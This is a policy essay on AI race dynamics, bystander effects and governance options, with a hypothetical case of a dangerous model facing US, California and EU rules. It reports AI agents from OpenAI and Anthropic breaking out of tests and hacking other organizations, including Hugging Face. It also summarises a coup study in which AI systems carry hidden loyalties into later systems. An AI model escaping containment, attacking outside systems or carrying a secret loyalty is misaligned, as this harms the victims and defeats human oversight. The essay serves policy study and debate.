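| One rule for all companies | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. The large benefit of the common rule also depends on assuming that safety researchers learn quickly. If extra time taught them nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies. The model is more useful for showing which rules would change a company's incentives. For example, the White House accord would not slow this race because it does not limit how fast each company moves.

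*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. More than 300 people played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

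The experimenters tested, as planned, whether players were more careful at 90% than at 60%, and found no significant difference. Later analysis suggested that players made unsafe choices more often after their opponent had made one, and when they were behind. This fits the idea that rivals provoke one another, but the experimenters had not planned that analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people would act if the disaster affected everyone.

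### Waiting for someone else to step in

The race models are about developers who do too much, but people who could stop them may also do too little because each expects another to intervene. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener reported it, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

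The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in 1985 that even a calculating person may hold back in this way. Suppose several agencies learn of a dangerous model. Stopping it is worth 100 to each, and an agency that steps in loses 20 to lawsuits and wasted time. An agency on its own would always act. When all follow the same equilibrium strategy, the chance that none acts is 4% with two agencies, 13% with five and 18% with twenty.

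There are signs of diffusion of responsibility in AI policy. The policymakers and industry insiders whom Yudkowsky and Soares met each counted on the other group to handle the risk. The US Senate's slowness to investigate the Hugging Face break-in may be another sign, though the summer recess could also explain it.

*Would I Be Helped?* (2020), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were present. But bystanders can see a street fight, while a dangerous model inside a company may be visible only to its staff. An official who hears of it may reasonably assume that someone better informed is already dealing with it.

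### Reasons that several developers could be safer

Competing developers can learn from one another's failures. In a model by Choi and colleagues, two companies choose whether to release an AI product now or test it for longer. If one releases early, the other learns something about whether its own similar product is safe. Each may therefore wait for the other to go first, and both can end up more cautious than if they had planned their releases together to maximize joint profit. A race to the bottom is more likely when the first company to release gains a large advantage.

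That kind of learning requires companies to withdraw bad products and tell one another what went wrong. A company could withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded or one that had escaped its control.

Markets can also punish unsafe products. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that a risky release could damage a company's reputation and its users' trust. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island," a reference to the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which competition leads companies to invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated, although it also lowers the profits that pay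 for that investment. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes accept a costly delay.

Customers mainly punish harm they can see and trace to a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace, and that much of it falls on people who never bought the product. Customers also could not punish a company after a catastrophe that destroyed the market.

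Another argument for having many developers is that the others need not repeat one developer's mistake. Whether this helps depends on how far the harm spreads. In the example with five developers and independent errors, if a bad system hurts only its own maker's customers, all five developers would have to err for everyone to be hurt, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000. If any one bad system would hurt everyone, the chance is 41%. Having many developers is therefore a good safeguard against a faulty medical chatbot but a poor one against an AI that nobody can contain. These calculations leave out the dangers of centralized control that a single planner would bring.

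Some critics reject the idea of a race. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new discoveries, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover ahead. If so, companies have less to gain by cutting corners. Choi and colleagues think being first does help, because early users provide data for improving a model and find it hard to switch later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that rivals may feel pressure to race but denies that racing is in their interest, partly because racing makes their opponents more likely to race too.

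But a company can feel this pressure without expecting a permanent advantage. If its leaders believe they would lose their investors and best researchers by being six months late, they may hurry even if a rival could copy their work within a year.

### What nobody has measured

The models give good reason to think that an uncoordinated industry is more dangerous if a single company could harm everyone irreversibly, companies gain by being first, and their errors are not all the same. They do not show how much more dangerous it is, because their most important quantities are not estimated from data.

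The 10% error rate is an example. If each of five developers had a 1% chance of wrongly approving a catastrophic system, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 5%. If each had a 30% chance, it would be 83%. Nobody can calculate the true rate from past catastrophes, because AI has not yet caused one of that kind. There is also no agreed way to measure hostility between companies, and a chief executive's public insults are a poor guide to how much risk he would accept to beat a rival.

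Evidence about safety work is also thin. In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The 2026 edition found limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures would work in the long term.

Researchers could partly measure how often companies' safety teams make mistakes and how much those mistakes overlap. An outside laboratory could give several teams the same set of models, some deliberately trained to behave dangerously, and count how often each team approved a dangerous model and how often all of them missed the same one. The error rates would be rough, and the results would cover only the dangers the laboratory had thought to include.

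## Policies for a world without a central planner

Campaigners who want safer AI have no single planner to persuade, so they have to change what many companies and officials do. They could push governments to give one office clear responsibility, make companies disclose what they know, let courts and auditors police them, centralize or ban the most dangerous work, or keep power dispersed while they prepare. Centralizing the work would create the planner that AI now lacks, and some researchers think this could be more dangerous than having none.

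### A dangerous discovery under current rules

A hypothetical company in San Francisco has several billion dollars in yearly sales and many customers in Europe. On 1 April its testers find that an unfinished model can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. The company plans to release the model on 1 June.

Federal law does not require the company to tell anyone. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department, but the government abandoned it after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the rule would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months.

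California's SB 53 places most of its duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A worrying test result alone does not count as a critical safety incident. Developers must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally, normally every three months.

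The EU's AI Act covers smaller models, starting at those trained with about 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, then assess and reduce any serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also requires a risk report when the model goes on sale. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale.

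| Date | US federal rules | California | EU | Where nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April: testers find the ability | No duty to report | The next summary may not be due until the end of June | The Commission knows the model is large, but not what it can do | Nobody has to warn outsiders promptly |
| April: staff use the model in their work | Commerce might bar foreign nationals from using it | The company must follow its own framework | Probably exempt as research | Nobody outside has to decide whether this use should stop |
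| 1 May: the company volunteers for frontier model review | Officials get up to 30 days' access | No role | No role | Nobody has to act on a bad result |
| 1 June: release | No license needed | The company publishes its report | The AI Office, which enforces the Act, gets a risk report; the Commission can restrict the model later, with no deadline | Nobody has to approve the release |

Officials might still step in. In June 2026, a letter from the commerce secretary was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models at once. But there was no rule that would have let Anthropic anticipate the letter or that would require the secretary to send another.

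An employee could also warn of a danger. Winter and Bullock point out that SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team would depend mainly on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, but the company may not have broken any law. No federal agency is responsible for receiving such warnings.

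Each response would change this story in a different way.

| Response | What its supporters think is wrong | What would change in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible office | Officials improvise, and nobody knows who decides | Officials would score the danger and follow a response agreed in advance |
| Disclosure | Outsiders do not know what the companies know | Regulators would hear of the discovery in April |
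| Lawsuits and audits | Companies gamble with other people's safety | An auditor would check the tests, and the company would pay for any damage |
| A government project | Private companies are too careless with a technology as powerful as a weapon | The government would control the model |
| A ban | Nobody can safely build superintelligence | The company could not build a more capable successor that might become superintelligent |
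| Dispersed power | A few people could end up controlling everyone else through AI | Several independent bodies would have similar models and could check one another |
| Building capacity first | Governments know too little to write good rules | Trained officials could act quickly if the danger became clear |

### One office with clear authority

In an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bailey argues that the confusion of June 2026 arose because the government lacked a reliable way to measure AI risk, an agreed process for acting on it, and an institution able to do either. He wants the country to settle in advance "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse."

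Companies would give the government regular access to models before release. Officials would score each danger much as security experts score software flaws, a method Anthropic has proposed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each score would lead to a response chosen beforehand. In the hypothetical case, a high score might mean the company had to fix the model before release. Bailey would strengthen the Commerce Department's testing center and connect it to the national security agencies. He does not ask for a single office with power over everything, and he says the government should not use early access to seize control of releases.

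Britain's AI Security Institute is an example of a better-funded testing body. Winter and Bullock say it has received roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and that two British governments have made hiring researchers from frontier AI companies one of its main targets. But the institute cannot block the release of a model, so a body like it would fill only part of the gap.

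An office like this is most likely to fail by becoming weak or political. The head of the American center left after three months in 2026, and its staff were later asked to report informally to the White House. Companies can pay experts many times a government salary, so the office might struggle to hire people able to check the companies' work. A mistake by a single office could also affect everyone. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may instead recommend dividing the work among several agencies.

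### Making companies disclose

Disclosure rules assume that companies know things the public and governments need to know. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the law firm Jenner & Block calls SB 53 the nation's first law regulating frontier developers. The law relies mainly on publication, so researchers, journalists and customers can read a company's safety framework and complain if the company doesn't follow it.

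Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Only the state attorney general can seek a penalty under the law, so a watchdog's complaint may not lead to one even if it is correct.

The European rules have larger penalties. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the SB 53 maximum is about 26 minutes of revenue, and the European maximum is $600 million, or about eleven days.

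The Commission is now deciding whether to use these powers for the first time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

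*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said it had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

Some lawyers think the research exemption puts these incidents out of the Commission's reach, because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the break-outs as a failure to assess risk properly. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only once a model goes on sale, even though an agent can attack other people's computers months earlier.

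Disclosure fails when nobody has to act on what a company discloses, or when there are too few people to do so. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff. Disclosure may also come too late. California says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a similar attack could be over before even the European code's five-day deadline.

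### Lawsuits and audits

Lawsuits do not require a central planner. Anyone with the right to sue can bring a case after something goes wrong, so legislators do not have to predict each danger. The risk of being sued also gives companies a reason to prevent harm to other people.

Suppose better containment for tests costs $40 million and removes a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage. It prevents $50 million in expected damage, so a company that knew it would have to pay for any damage would buy it. If the company thought it had only an even chance of having to pay, its expected saving would be $25 million, and it would probably go without the containment.

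California's suit against OpenAI is the most important test so far. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws far older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. It says that weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

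No court has ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google and Anthropic have reported similar break-outs. If the problem is that common, a ruling against OpenAI would serve as a warning to the whole industry.

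Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In the invented case, a win for California might lead the company's lawyers to insist on better containment in April, although no regulator had asked for it.

The Hugging Face break-in happened even though California already had some authority over OpenAI. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

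Other states have also acted. Florida had earlier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, calling ChatGPT a defective product, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports. Fifteen states have demanded more information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

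But lawsuits are slow. Santa Clara County, California, sued lead-paint makers in 2000 in what became a public nuisance case, and the companies did not settle until 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only after someone learns of the danger. The threat of damages also weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so damages alone give it too little reason to prevent one.

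Audits can catch problems earlier. Bailey reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor may get a lenient one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning $52 million from the company in 2000.

### A government project or a global ban

Two more drastic proposals would take the decision away from companies. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon people had ever built and that "improvising won't cut it." As Winter and Bullock summarize his proposal, the US government would stop private companies from working on the most powerful AI and spend trillions of dollars building it in a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

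A government project could end the race among American companies and protect its models from spies better than a start-up could. It would also leave one group of managers to decide how much risk to take. If they feared that China was close behind, they might take the same shortcuts on safety as the companies they had replaced.

ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence. The ban would have to cover American companies, foreign governments such as China's, and groups that answer to no government. ControlAI does not support a moratorium on data centers, which it says would not address the risk of extinction. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

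A ban on superintelligence would be at least as hard to police as a pact among companies. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips, which are easier to detect than a germ laboratory, but better training methods could reduce the number needed.

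In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote that a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development had no realistic chance in the near future. Since then, several company heads have backed slower development, and the United States and China have begun talks on AI safety. A limited agreement therefore looks more likely, though neither government has proposed a ban.

### How a planner could seize power

The most serious objection to centralizing AI development is that whoever ran the project could use it to take over the country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might do this in an established democracy.

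Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse an order. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations helped turn the public against Nixon. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove this protection:

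1. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A president might insist that military robots obey him, and the robots' makers might fail to specify what they should do when his orders are illegal.
2. Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty. The head of an AI project could tell the systems that do its research to hide such a loyalty in the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the army.
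3. A few people could keep the best AI for themselves. They could use it to design weapons, hack military systems or find legal ways around the limits on their power.

These dangers reinforce one another. In the report's fictional example, the US government puts all frontier AI work into one project in 2030. The project's head replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has that AI build hidden loyalty to him into every later system. No outside body understands the technology well enough to notice. When he disagrees with the president about a war, his robots surround the White House.

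A single project would make each step easier. With no rival of similar ability, nobody could check its work reliably. The army would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect every system. Without competitors, the project would also have little reason to share its best models. Even a short lead might be decisive. The report gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much AI progress as the previous three years did.

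Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If a government creates one anyway, they want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and they suggest that the legislature approve its senior appointments. Several companies could have licenses to adapt and sell the project's models.

They also propose safeguards that would apply with or without a central project. Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty. Armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Outside auditors should see a model's training data as well as its answers. In one experiment the report cites, teams with access to the training data discovered a model's hidden aim, while a team that could only question the model did not.

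Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They hope that some would survive because other powerful people would resist losing them, and that other protections would keep an opportunist from ever getting an easy chance.

The argument depends on AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, and nobody can estimate the chance of a coup from past cases. But part of this scenario has moved closer to reality since April 2025. According to Bailey, Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, although people still direct its research. Several companies also keep stronger models than the ones they sell, so a chief executive could misuse exclusive access even without a government project.

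Governments can also abuse their existing powers. Winter and Bullock say the Trump administration appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They add that officials might need those powers in a real AI emergency.

The coup objection is much stronger against a project that builds the most powerful AI than against an office that tests it. A corrupt testing office could favor the president's friends or delay their rivals, but it would not command an army of AI systems. A ban falls in between, because nobody would have superintelligence to misuse if it worked, but an exemption for one government's secret laboratory would give that laboratory the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

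### Dispersed power and open options

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that danger does not justify putting someone in charge. He writes that "no one entity should be in charge," including the government, a company that cares about safety, or a well-behaved AI. He points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists when the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' data, but that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. He credits America's success to checks and balances more than to wise presidents.

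Barak's example of dispersed power is the personal computer. In the 1970s hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines to replace the giant computers made by companies such as IBM, and their movement led to the Apple II. Barak admits that AI is becoming more centralized, since better models need ever larger data centers. He thinks people can still choose to spread control, but he offers principles more than a way to do it. Spreading control also wouldn't solve the unilateralist's curse, in which one of many independent actors misjudges a risk and does something harmful that the others would have avoided.

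Winter and Bullock think AI could transform society within ten years, but they are deeply uncertain how. Governments have often regulated new technologies badly when they tried to predict them, but building a competent agency takes years. Winter and Bullock would therefore avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to write good ones.

They would require companies to report risks confidentially to the federal government, and protect employees who warned the government of a serious danger. They would also pay for more testing, help companies guard their models against theft, and set up a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. Agencies could update the definition of a frontier model. SB 1047's fixed threshold of $100 million would soon have been out of date. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose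 final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

To limit abuse, they leave out broader emergency powers and suggest allowing officials to use only AI that refuses illegal orders. Reporting rules and testing laboratories would help the government protect people without adding much to its power to threaten them.

The plan needs Congress to pass several of these measures, but Congress has not passed even the popular ones. Governments could also wait too long to act. Winter and Bullock published their essay three months before the attack on Hugging Face, and they accept that preparation will no longer be enough if severe risks appear.

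The "if-then" rules they suggest, which would restrict companies only after a specified event, could help. If a model can attack a power station without human help, a law might require the company to tell a named federal office within a day and keep the model in a secure environment until the office clears it. In the invented case, the company would have to tell the office by 2 April, and somebody would have to decide before 1 June. But Congress would have to name the office and give it enough staff to judge the test, and a company could avoid the rule by not testing its models for this ability.
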